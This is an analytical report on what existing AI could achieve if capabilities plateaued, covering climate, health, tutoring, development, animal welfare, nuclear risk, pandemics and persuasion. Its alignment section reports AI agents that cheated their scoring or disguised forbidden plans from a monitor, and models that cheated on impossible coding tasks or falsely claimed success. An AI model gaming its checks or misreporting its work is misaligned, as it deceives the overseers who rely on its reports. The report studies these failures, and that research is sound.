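Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate that AI could cut annual emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035 in just three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. The IEA estimates that AI could cut energy-related emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or about 5%. The IEA's estimate is especially relevant to a plateau in AI capabilities because it covers existing applications.

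| | IEA | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Annual saving by 2035, in billions of tonnes | 1.4 (carbon dioxide) | 3.2–5.4 (all greenhouse gases) |
| Annual emissions from computing, in billions of tonnes | 0.3–0.5, for all data centres | 0.4–1.6, added by AI and data centres |
| Share of the saving that would cancel those emissions | 21–36% | 7–50% |

The last row is the emissions divided by the savings. On these figures, AI could help the climate overall even if adoption fell well short of expectations, but the margin is small in the worst case. The emissions from computing are also more certain than the savings, because data centres use electricity whether or not the work they run reduces emissions. The IEA put data centres' electricity use at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected it to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

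The IEA's estimated saving of 1.4 billion tonnes assumes that the tools are widely adopted, and the agency warns that nothing currently under way would ensure this. If firms achieved only half of the saving by 2035, and data centres emitted 0.3 billion tonnes, the net reduction would be 0.4 billion tonnes, or about 1.4% of energy-related emissions.

Stern and colleagues estimate savings of 1.8 billion tonnes from electricity, 0.5 to 0.6 billion from cars, and 0.9 to 3.0 billion from meat and dairy. Nearly all of the difference between the low and high totals therefore comes from how fast people switch to alternative proteins, which depends on taste and price as well as research. Cheaper energy services could also increase demand. For example, if self-driving cars made travel more pleasant, people might switch to them from trains.

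A longer plateau would give slow industries more time to adopt the tools, and developers might use less electricity to train new models. A carbon price would probably do more, because it would raise fuel costs and give the owner of a cement plant a stronger reason to install fuel-saving software.

### Which goals existing AI brings nearer

The labels below describe the likely effect of existing AI over a fifteen-year plateau. The label for new materials is the least certain. It would be higher if laboratories learned to test durability quickly, as battery researchers have begun to do.

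| Goal | Effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Accelerated | AI can both find a proof and check it |
| Understanding the proofs | Unchanged, or worse | People still have to work through them, and there are many more |
| Everyday weather forecasts | Accelerated and cheapened | Checking is nearly free, and past data are plentiful |
| Basic research on little-studied proteins | Accelerated | Predicted structures give laboratories a starting point |
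| New materials and catalysts | Mostly cheapened | Making and testing samples sets the date |
| Better batteries | Partly accelerated | Early prediction shortens tests, but factories still take years |
| Fusion power | Cheapened | Control is one of several obstacles |
| Capacity on existing power lines | Accelerated | Operators lack information that software can supply |
| New power lines and permits | Mostly unchanged | Reviews, disputes and construction set the date |
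| Carbon pricing | Unchanged | Governments lack support for it, not analysis |

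## Health care, schooling and economic development

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Where specialists are that scarce, software with some of their knowledge could make a large difference, even if it never improved beyond its 2026 level. Field trials have found that AI tools help health workers make better decisions and can raise pupils' test scores. The trials have not yet shown that patients end up healthier, and none of those described below followed pupils long enough to see whether they later earn more.

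### Breast screening in Sweden

Radiologists are scarce in Sweden, and European guidelines recommend that two of them read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), AI screening cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms.

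Finding more cancers helps patients only if it prevents worse ones later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed in the two years after a clear scan. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ecancer calls this a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI screening is not much worse than double reading.

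Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI than without it (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may have appeared after the two years, and finding those early could save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up should help to separate the two. AI clearly makes screening cheaper in a country that already has scanners, surgeons and enough radiologists for at least one to read every scan.

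### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes in the background. A green light means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one opens a warning that the officer must read before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with AI. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

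A randomised trial followed in 2025. Agweyu and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days (including death and symptoms that don't clear up), occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, so the 23% is weak evidence of a benefit.

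Experts' ratings of care did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, they were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had AI. The model cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, but these figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

There are several possible reasons why better decisions did not bring measurably better health:

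- Most patients in primary care recover anyway. One of the researchers told Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.
- Clinicians often disregarded the advice. In 1,000 visits with red warnings, they followed the advice fully in 195 and partly in 573. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716.
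- Later steps failed. Only about 5% of patients at risk of diabetes had a test, and only about a fifth of those newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment.
- Penda was already unusually good. A simple reminder system without AI, together with other reforms, had raised its compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year.

A worse clinic might gain more from AI, but it might also lack the electronic records that the tool needs. A clinic that has not tried simple reminders may do better to buy those first. GPT-4o was much weaker than the systems of autumn 2026, so the same tool with a newer model would probably give better advice, though that would not by itself get more patients tested.

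### AI tutors

Trials of AI tutoring report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a gain of 0.26 in Sierra Leone, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of Microsoft's Copilot in Nigeria. The sample was 800 pupils, according to *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria* (Vota, 2025).

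Three trials come from richer countries. *One Click Away* (2026) covers two years of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi had human tutors check every message the AI drafted. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic.

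| Trial | Pupils and duration | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English | About 800, six weeks | Pupils outside the after-school programme | 0.23 standard deviations |
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,763 in 48 classes, eight weeks | Ordinary maths lessons | 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee, maths | 18 middle schools, two years | Usual remedial sessions | 0.06–0.08 standard deviations a year |
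| Britain, maths | 165 in five schools | Human tutors alone | 66% solved new problems, against 61% |
| United States, technical topics | 211 undergraduates, one session | Same time limit without AI | 0.21 standard deviations a week later |

The African results sound larger when researchers convert them into years of schooling. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* compares the gains from six weeks in Nigeria to nearly two years of typical learning. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* cites an estimate that a school year in poorer countries raises literacy by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. A gain of 0.26 is 1.2 to 1.7 times that, which reflects how little pupils learn in a normal year as well as how much the tutor helped. The Nigerian pupils also had extra sessions with a teacher, so AI may not account for the whole gain.

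The long American trial is the best guide to which gains might last through a plateau, and its gains are much smaller. Even active users in Tennessee gained only about 0.14 standard deviations over a year. Enthusiasm may fade after a few weeks, or American pupils may have had less to gain because their usual lessons were better. It would take a trial of two years or more in a poor country to tell which explanation is right.

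In both African trials, stronger pupils gained more. The Sierra Leone figures imply that a pupil one standard deviation below average would gain only about 0.06. Weaker pupils may struggle to read the tutor's explanations or to use the device, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily solve either problem.

It also matters whether pupils use AI to learn or to avoid work. Contractor and Reyes found that students who asked ChatGPT for explanations kept an advantage a week later. Those who had it write their essays submitted better essays but did not write better ones when they worked alone. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which draws on records from a commercial maths platform, links generative AI to shorter study time and less knowledge. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned and led the lessons,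 and Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages.

### Forecasts for farmers

Farmers can benefit from a forecast only if it changes what they do. In a 2024 paper, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues described a randomised trial in 250 Indian villages that gave some farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that it would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who learned that it would come earlier spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs. New AI weather models could supply similar forecasts cheaply, though the one in the trial did not come from such a model.

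India began sending AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 2025. Reaching that many farmers is impressive, but it does not show that harvests improved. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) cites earlier research in which text-message weather services raised yields by up to 66% in sub-Saharan Africa, but that figure doesn't measure what AI would add. A farmer who expects a late monsoon may also need different seed, a loan to buy it and enough trust in the forecast to risk a season's income.

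### From a tuberculosis scan to a cure

In tuberculosis screening, much of a tool's benefit can disappear at later steps. After software such as CAD4TB+, which Kudymowa mentions, flags an X-ray, a laboratory still has to confirm the disease, and patients usually take drugs for about six months.

1. The software flags 45 of the 50. It also flags 30% of the people without the disease, so about 3,030 people need a laboratory test.
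2. At $10 a test, the laboratory work costs $30,300, or about $670 for each of the 45 cases.
3. Five of the 45 never get a result, five more never start treatment, and another five stop taking the drugs early. That leaves 30 who complete treatment.
4. Perfect software would flag all 50. With the same rate of loss at each later step, 33 people would complete treatment.
5. If the programme kept the existing software but halved the losses at each later step, 37 people would complete treatment.

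Perfect software would also save nearly all of the laboratory bill, and the programme could spend that money on following up patients. Existing AI can help by sending reminders and listing patients who have missed appointments, but somebody still has to visit those who do not answer.

Treatment lasts about six months, so clinics that start 50 patients a week have about 1,300 under treatment at any time. If screening doubles the number who start, that total will rise to 2,600 within six months, and the clinics will need roughly twice the drugs and staff time.

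AI has less to offer in distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria, because most of the cost is physical. Suppose a charity spends $5 on each net: $2 to buy it, $2.50 to transport it and hand it out, and $0.50 on planning and monitoring. If AI halves the planning and monitoring cost, a budget of $1 million pays for about 210,500 nets instead of 200,000, a gain of 5%. Eliminating that cost entirely would raise the number by only 11%. The nets wear out after about three years, so the charity would have to repeat the physical work about five times during a fifteen-year plateau. AI could help more than these savings suggest if better data revealed villages that earlier campaigns had missed.

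### Three explanations of why countries stay poor

Bednets, tutors and clinics can improve many lives without making a country rich. In the Rethink Priorities report, Jamie Elsey and Ruby Emerson use three traditions in development economics to examine how AI might affect whole economies. Each tradition has a different explanation of what holds poor countries back.

The geographic tradition emphasises heat, disease, poor soils and distance from the sea. Average income in the tropics was about 70% of that in temperate countries in 1820 and 25% in 1992. AI looks most promising for overcoming these geographic disadvantages, because part of the problem is missing knowledge. Neglected tropical diseases account for about 12% of the global disease burden but less than 1% of research spending. AI could help find treatments, breed crops that survive heat and drought, improve tropical weather forecasts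 and assess borrowers who have no credit history.

Such gains may not lead to sustained growth. Elsey and Emerson compare them with M-Pesa, the mobile payment service that spread through East Africa. M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but the evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is much weaker.

In the institutional tradition, prosperity depends mainly on whether laws and governments protect property and restrain the powerful. AI could help a competent government to collect taxes or detect fraud in public contracts. Under a repressive government, it could make matters worse in several ways:

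- Cheap surveillance and censorship could keep rulers in power even if they provided poor schools and no growth.
- Automation could make elites less dependent on educated workers, and so less willing to pay for schools or share power.
- Demand for the minerals used in chips and power equipment could enrich rulers who then have little need of taxpayers. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, for example, a boom in unregulated rare-earth mining helped to finance the regime.
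- Skilled people could leave, taking with them expertise that the state and the economy need.

The third tradition emphasises trade and industry. Countries from Britain to South Korea grew richer by moving workers from farms into factories. Manufacturing productivity in poor countries has tended to catch up with the world's best even where institutions are weak, which is much less common in farming and most services. But poor countries attract factories largely because their wages are low, and cheap automation elsewhere would erode that advantage. This route was already narrowing before AI, as many people leaving farms found only informal service work. AI also threatens alternatives such as call centres, data entry and basic programming.

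Rethink Priorities concludes that the constraints AI eases most clearly may not be the ones that hold countries back. An optimistic case would require that geography is the main constraint, that AI doesn't seriously damage institutions, and that factory-led growth remains possible or something replaces it. Elsey and Emerson doubt all three. They expect real but partial gains in health and farming, and want development funders to give more attention to trade, access to AI and the control of mineral wealth.

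Elsey and Emerson's report discusses increasingly capable AI, but the balance of risks would change if AI capabilities plateaued. Existing models can sort through millions of messages for a censor or answer routine calls, so the threats to accountable government and to service jobs would remain. Factory work such as sewing shirts is safer without cheap, dexterous robots, so a plateau would probably give countries longer to develop through manufacturing than Elsey and Emerson fear.

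### Whether AI eases the wrong constraints

The claim that AI eases the wrong constraints relies heavily on historical evidence about institutions. Many regions that were rich in 1500 are poor today, and economists trace many of these reversals to exploitative colonial rule. Geography can't easily explain them, since it didn't change much. Parts of Peru where colonial rulers forced people to work in mines are still poorer than comparable areas. But this evidence covers centuries, and it doesn't show that institutions will matter more than disease in every country over the next fifteen years.

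The claim also depends on whether bad government sets a firm ceiling on income or only reduces the return on other improvements. Under a firm ceiling, better health will not make the country richer. But if healthier workers would raise output by 6% in a well-governed country, and bad government halves that gain, output still rises by 3%. Rethink Priorities' argument is therefore strongest where government is so predatory that people cannot keep what they earn, and weakest where a fairly competent government faces a heavy burden of disease.

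Optimists can also reply that cheap expertise might improve government. A small tax office could use AI to compare tax returns with property records, and a town council could use it to check a contractor's terms for unfavourable clauses. Journalists and opposition parties could use similar tools to examine the budget. In Devex's *GenAI for global health*, staff of the health organisations PATH and Medtronic LABS suggest that countries without entrenched systems might move faster, because they can design new ones around AI. They point to Rwanda, whose health financing rules already allow services that would be impossible in richer countries.

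Elsey and Emerson answer that software can't supply the political will to tax powerful people, and might only make a bad government look like a good one. They add that South Korea and Taiwan succeeded partly because officials worked closely with businesses without coming under their control, a balance that took decades to achieve.

Both sides could be right about different governments. One way to tell which side is right about a particular government is to look at what it does with the information it already has. If auditors report missing money every year and nobody acts, a tool that finds more missing money will change little. If officials pursue the cases they know about but have too few accountants to find the rest, AI could increase what the state can do.

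A second reply is that better health and education are worth having even if they don't speed up growth. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Better care could therefore save many lives even if the economy grew no faster. Rethink Priorities accepts that these gains are valuable, but warns that damage to institutions and trade could outweigh them. A funder who wants to prevent deaths in the next ten years can reasonably give this warning less weight than one who wants to raise incomes over the next fifty years.

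### What the tools need around them

The 4 cents per patient in Kenya covers only the use of the model. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017 and had years of experience with automated reminders. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version of AI Consult, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic and adjusted the warnings, because clinicians ignore a system that interrupts them too often. Korom and colleagues found that the benefits grew once managers encouraged staff to use the tool.

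Fewer than half of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and closing the gap would cost nearly $5 billion, according to Devex. Only 37% of people in the region use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. Smaller models that run on a phone would help, as would tools that use services people already know. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in Ghana of a maths tutor that worked through WhatsApp and required a phone for only one hour a week.

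Schools need teachers' time as well as devices. Teachers in the Sierra Leone trial had a day of training, and their pupils shared tablets or computers in pairs. The teachers set the goals, wrote the opening questions and led a discussion afterwards. The programme worked with teachers involved in this way, so a ministry that bought only the tablets might not get the same results.

All of these systems also need maintenance after the trial ends. Kudymowa notes that American aid cuts in 2025 disrupted health surveys and information systems in many countries, and she therefore advises funders to expect longer timelines and higher costs. Even if the AI model stayed the same for years, a health ministry would still have to replace broken computers, update treatment guidelines and keep drugs in stock.

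## Animal welfare, security and political causes

Ending factory farming, preventing nuclear war and preparing for pandemics all depend partly on what people value, what governments will agree to and who holds power. Software can't supply political will, but each cause also includes research, monitoring or design work, and existing AI can do some of it. AI could therefore help with part of each cause even if it plateaued before becoming transformative. It might also influence the politics, since experiments published in 2026 suggest that AI can change people's minds, though the effect fades.

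### Meat without animals

Cultivated meat is animal tissue that companies grow from cells in tanks called bioreactors. The cells live in a growth medium, a liquid containing sugars, amino acids and other nutrients. According to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry*, the first cultivated burger took two years to develop and cost €250,000 in 2013.

AI is well suited to finding a cheaper medium, because the possible mixtures are countless and a laboratory can test each one fairly quickly. Cosenza, Block and colleagues (2023), in *Multi‐objective Bayesian algorithm automatically discovers low‐cost high‐growth serum‐free media*, used an algorithm to choose each new batch of mixtures based on earlier results. Mouse muscle cells grew 23% more in one mixture than in the comparison medium, at 62.5% of the cost, so the same growth cost about half as much. The start-up Pythag Tech is using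 AI to improve media, cell lines and how bioreactors are run, and plans to license the results to food companies, according to Food Ingredients First's *Pythag Tech CEO on using AI to tackle cultivated meat’s cost*. The only evidence so far that this will lower costs is the company's own claim.

The growth medium may no longer be the main problem for cultivated meat. GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026), from a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, notes that several companies announced media costs of $0.20 a litre or less in 2025, more than 99% lower than a few years earlier. Suppose a kilogram of meat needs 20 litres of medium, and the equipment, energy and staff cost another $16. At $0.20 a litre, the medium costs $4 and the total is $20. If AI halves the cost of the medium, the total falls by only 10%. At $20 a litre, the same improvement would have cut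 the total by almost half.

Above all, the cultivated meat industry lacks money for factories. GFI found that cultivated meat and seafood companies raised $73.9 million in 2025, down from $139 million in 2024. The Week reports that two prominent companies, Meatable and Believer Meats, closed within days of each other in late 2025, although Believer had built the world's largest cultivated meat factory. AI was improving rapidly during this period, so better research tools were evidently not enough to keep investors interested. Cheaper research could still help the remaining companies last longer on small budgets.

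Cultivated meat needs permission to be sold, even if it is cheap. Italy and Hungary have banned it, according to Food Ingredients First's *A very good time to invest* (2026), and the European Union's food safety authority could publish its first opinion on a cultivated product in early 2027. Food Engineering's *Cultured Meat Faces Old and New Obstacles* lists seven American states with bans or temporary suspensions, and explains that those with long-term bans often wanted to protect their farmers. A cheaper product would threaten those farmers more, so success in the laboratory could lead to more bans.

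Plant-based meat is easier to make and sell, but people have to like it enough to buy it again. In *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods*, Tac and Kuhl (2026) trained a model on burger recipes and used it to create six plant-based burgers. A chef kept the model's ingredients but adjusted the quantities. In a San Francisco restaurant, 101 non-vegetarians tasted the burgers without knowing what was in them. The mushroom burger matched a Big Mac's overall score of 5.3 out of 7, with less than a third of the estimated environmental impact. The next best burger scored 4.6.

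The Big Mac's score came from an earlier survey, so nobody compared the two burgers side by side. The results reflect the chef's skill as well as the model's, and they don't show that the burger would be affordable or that people would keep choosing it. Still, because taste tests take hours, recipe design is one of the few parts of this cause that existing AI could clearly accelerate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation* (2026), an earlier review by the same researchers, reports that most uses of AI in the field remain isolated prediction and optimisation tasks.

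Beef is also a poor target for anyone who mainly wants fewer animals on farms. One cow yields as much meat as a hundred or more chickens, so a chicken substitute would spare far more animals than an equally popular beef substitute.

### Welfare laws and farm sensors

Many animal charities try to improve conditions on farms rather than replace the farms. They lobby for laws and press supermarkets and restaurant chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens. AI can make this work cheaper, for example by searching thousands of company reports for broken promises. But a company usually changes suppliers when it expects refusing to cost more than agreeing, so finding a broken promise helps only if customers or investors care about it.

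Governments can also fail to act on good evidence. In 2021, after well over a million people had signed a petition, the European Commission promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose a phase-out of cages for farm animals. Better analysis would have made little difference, because the EU's food safety authority advised against cages for hens in early 2023 and the Commission still missed its deadline.

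Farmers have their own uses for AI. Cameras can spot lame chickens, and microphones can pick up coughing pigs before a person would notice that they are ill. Early treatment is better for the animals and saves the farmer money. The farmer can spend that saving in ways that undo the benefit:

1. A barn holds 20,000 chickens, and 20% of them become painfully lame, which is 4,000 birds.
2. A monitoring system cuts the rate to 16%, or 3,200 birds.
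3. Because the system makes disease easier to control, the farmer adds 5,000 chickens to the same barn.
4. At 16%, 4,000 of the 25,000 birds become lame, as many as before, and every bird has less space.

If monitoring also makes chicken cheaper, people may eat more of it, which would further increase the number of birds farmed. A legal limit on crowding would stop farms from packing birds more tightly and preserve the benefit of monitoring. Regulators could also require farms to share their sensor data, which would give inspectors evidence from every day of the year instead of only from occasional visits. The cameras could therefore help or harm chickens, depending on laws that AI does little to bring about.

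### Nuclear weapons

Arms control requires states to want limits and to be able to check one another's behaviour. AI can help with the checking by comparing satellite images of missile bases over time, searching trade records for suspicious purchases, and distinguishing the tremors of an underground nuclear test from those of small earthquakes.

In at least one important case, verification already works well, but some governments haven't agreed to the limits. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and its worldwide network of stations that monitor for explosions detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The treaty is still not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Opponents sometimes argue that cheats could escape detection. More accurate software would remove that argument,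 but it wouldn't give those governments a reason to accept limits.

States can also abandon a treaty they are able to verify. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Both countries could still count many of each other's launchers by satellite. The treaty expired in February 2026.

AI's effect on warning systems is harder to judge. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. AI that compared data from several kinds of sensor might catch such an error sooner and give leaders more time to think.

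However, most of a better warning system's alarms can still be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system never misses one. If it gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days, only about 1% of its alarms are real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that share rises to only about 9%. Officers who had seen very few false alarms might trust the next alarm too much, so the improvement could make an accidental war more likely.

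Better surveillance can also make a crisis more dangerous. The image analysis that helps inspectors count missile launchers would help an enemy target them too. Countries hide missiles on trucks and submarines so they can strike back after an attack. If AI helped an enemy find those missiles, their owner might feel pressure to use them before they were destroyed.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was not a treaty, and it would be very hard to verify, since satellites can't detect what software a command centre is running. A plateau would give governments more time to negotiate rules about AI in nuclear command before the systems changed again, though they might not use it.

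### Pandemic defence

AI can help people detect a new disease sooner. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage, and software can search it for sequences that are new or spreading unusually fast. If infections double every four days, an alert that comes two weeks earlier comes when there are about one-eleventh as many cases. That could allow officials to contain an outbreak that would otherwise spread too far. But the gain disappears if they spend those two weeks deciding whether to believe the alert. This kind of detection also depends on somebody collecting the sewage, and few governments pay for that on a large scale.

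Speeding up vaccine design would save less time. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of the time in between, so instant design would have made almost no difference to the authorisation date. At the end of 2021, when several vaccines were available, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

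AI could save more time if researchers used it before an outbreak. They could design vaccines against whole families of viruses and test their safety in small trials, so part of the slow work would already be done when a new virus appeared. Somebody would have to pay for trials of vaccines that might never be needed, which is also the difficulty with new antibiotics.

Other defences are mostly physical. A good respirator mask protects its wearer against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet, but a government has to buy the masks, store them and replace them as they age. The United States used up much of its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not rebuilt it by 2020. Ventilation and air filters can make offices and schools safer, but the building's owner pays for them and most of the benefit goes to other people. AI could reduce the running costs by turning up the fans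 only when rooms are full. It can't install the ducts, and using it to design a spare vaccine factory would not make the factory much cheaper.

Defenders also have to consider whether AI helps people who want to cause an outbreak. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of biology tasks for eight weeks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and the systems in the reference case are considerably stronger.

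During a plateau, the best model available to an attacker would stop improving, but open models would catch up, so more people could run one just as capable. Masks, filters and spare factories would help against a natural or deliberate outbreak, and fifteen years is long enough to build them. In pandemic defence, existing AI speeds up detection and some early vaccine research but barely changes the most expensive preparations.

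### The safety of later AI

A plateau would give researchers extra years to work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) before much more capable systems arrive. How much those years would help depends partly on whether AI can do some of the research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel:

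1. They read a survey of earlier research, and each proposed a training method.
2. A separate AI monitor checked the code for rule-breaking, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score.
4. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

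Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven failures that people worked on, the best AI method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Still, an agent cost far less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

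A smaller experiment more closely resembled the work of a leading laboratory. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full training. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, one through its fellowship programme, so independent replication would be valuable.

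All of this worked because the failures already had tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research have no such tests. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to infer what it would do from indirect evidence. People are often bad at this kind of judgement, and AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

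Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. But if half of each test's errors come from the same mistaken assumption, all three will miss it about 5% of the time, 50 times as often. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more of these shared errors than human research, because the agents have the same training.

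Bowkis and colleagues worry that developers will release a misaligned system before anyone finds the flaw in the safety assessment. During a plateau, when each new model is about as capable as the last, a mistaken assessment is less likely to lead to catastrophe, and researchers can learn from it. They could watch the same kind of system at work for years, find failures that nobody had thought to test for, and write new tests that agents could then work on.

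Some of that knowledge might not apply to later AI. If progress resumed in the 2040s because of a new method, techniques tailored to language models could be obsolete. Ways of checking automated research, laws that give outside evaluators access, and more trained people would be more likely to remain useful. A plateau could also shrink the field, since companies that had lost their investors might cut safety research, and the public might lose interest in a danger that had not arrived.

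Existing systems already give safety researchers plenty to do. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by their agents. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Those tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, but even a much lower rate would matter in a hospital or a tax office. Fraud, hacking and surveillance could also all grow during a plateau as more people learned to use the same tools.

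### Whether AI can change minds

The strongest challenge to the "untouched" label is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with a persuader without knowing whether it was a human or an AI. In the first three, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue, usually for about 15 minutes.

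The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They raised people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI raised it by another 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

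AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

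Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. AI can repeat a conversation cheaply, but nobody yet knows whether repetition would make the effect last. The researchers also paid participants to spend a quarter of an hour typing to a stranger about policy, and it would be hard to get most people to do that unpaid.

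If AI is this persuasive, animal welfare campaigns and the companies they oppose could both use it, and their efforts may cancel out. Suppose a charity has $200,000 and the egg industry has $1 million to campaign over a ban on cages. One conversation in 100 wins a vote for the side that paid for it, and each conversation costs $20 with a person or $1 with an AI.

| Situation | Votes won by the charity | Votes won by the industry | Industry's lead |
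|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuaders | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| AI persuaders, with unlimited listeners | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| AI persuaders, with 200,000 people willing to listen | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

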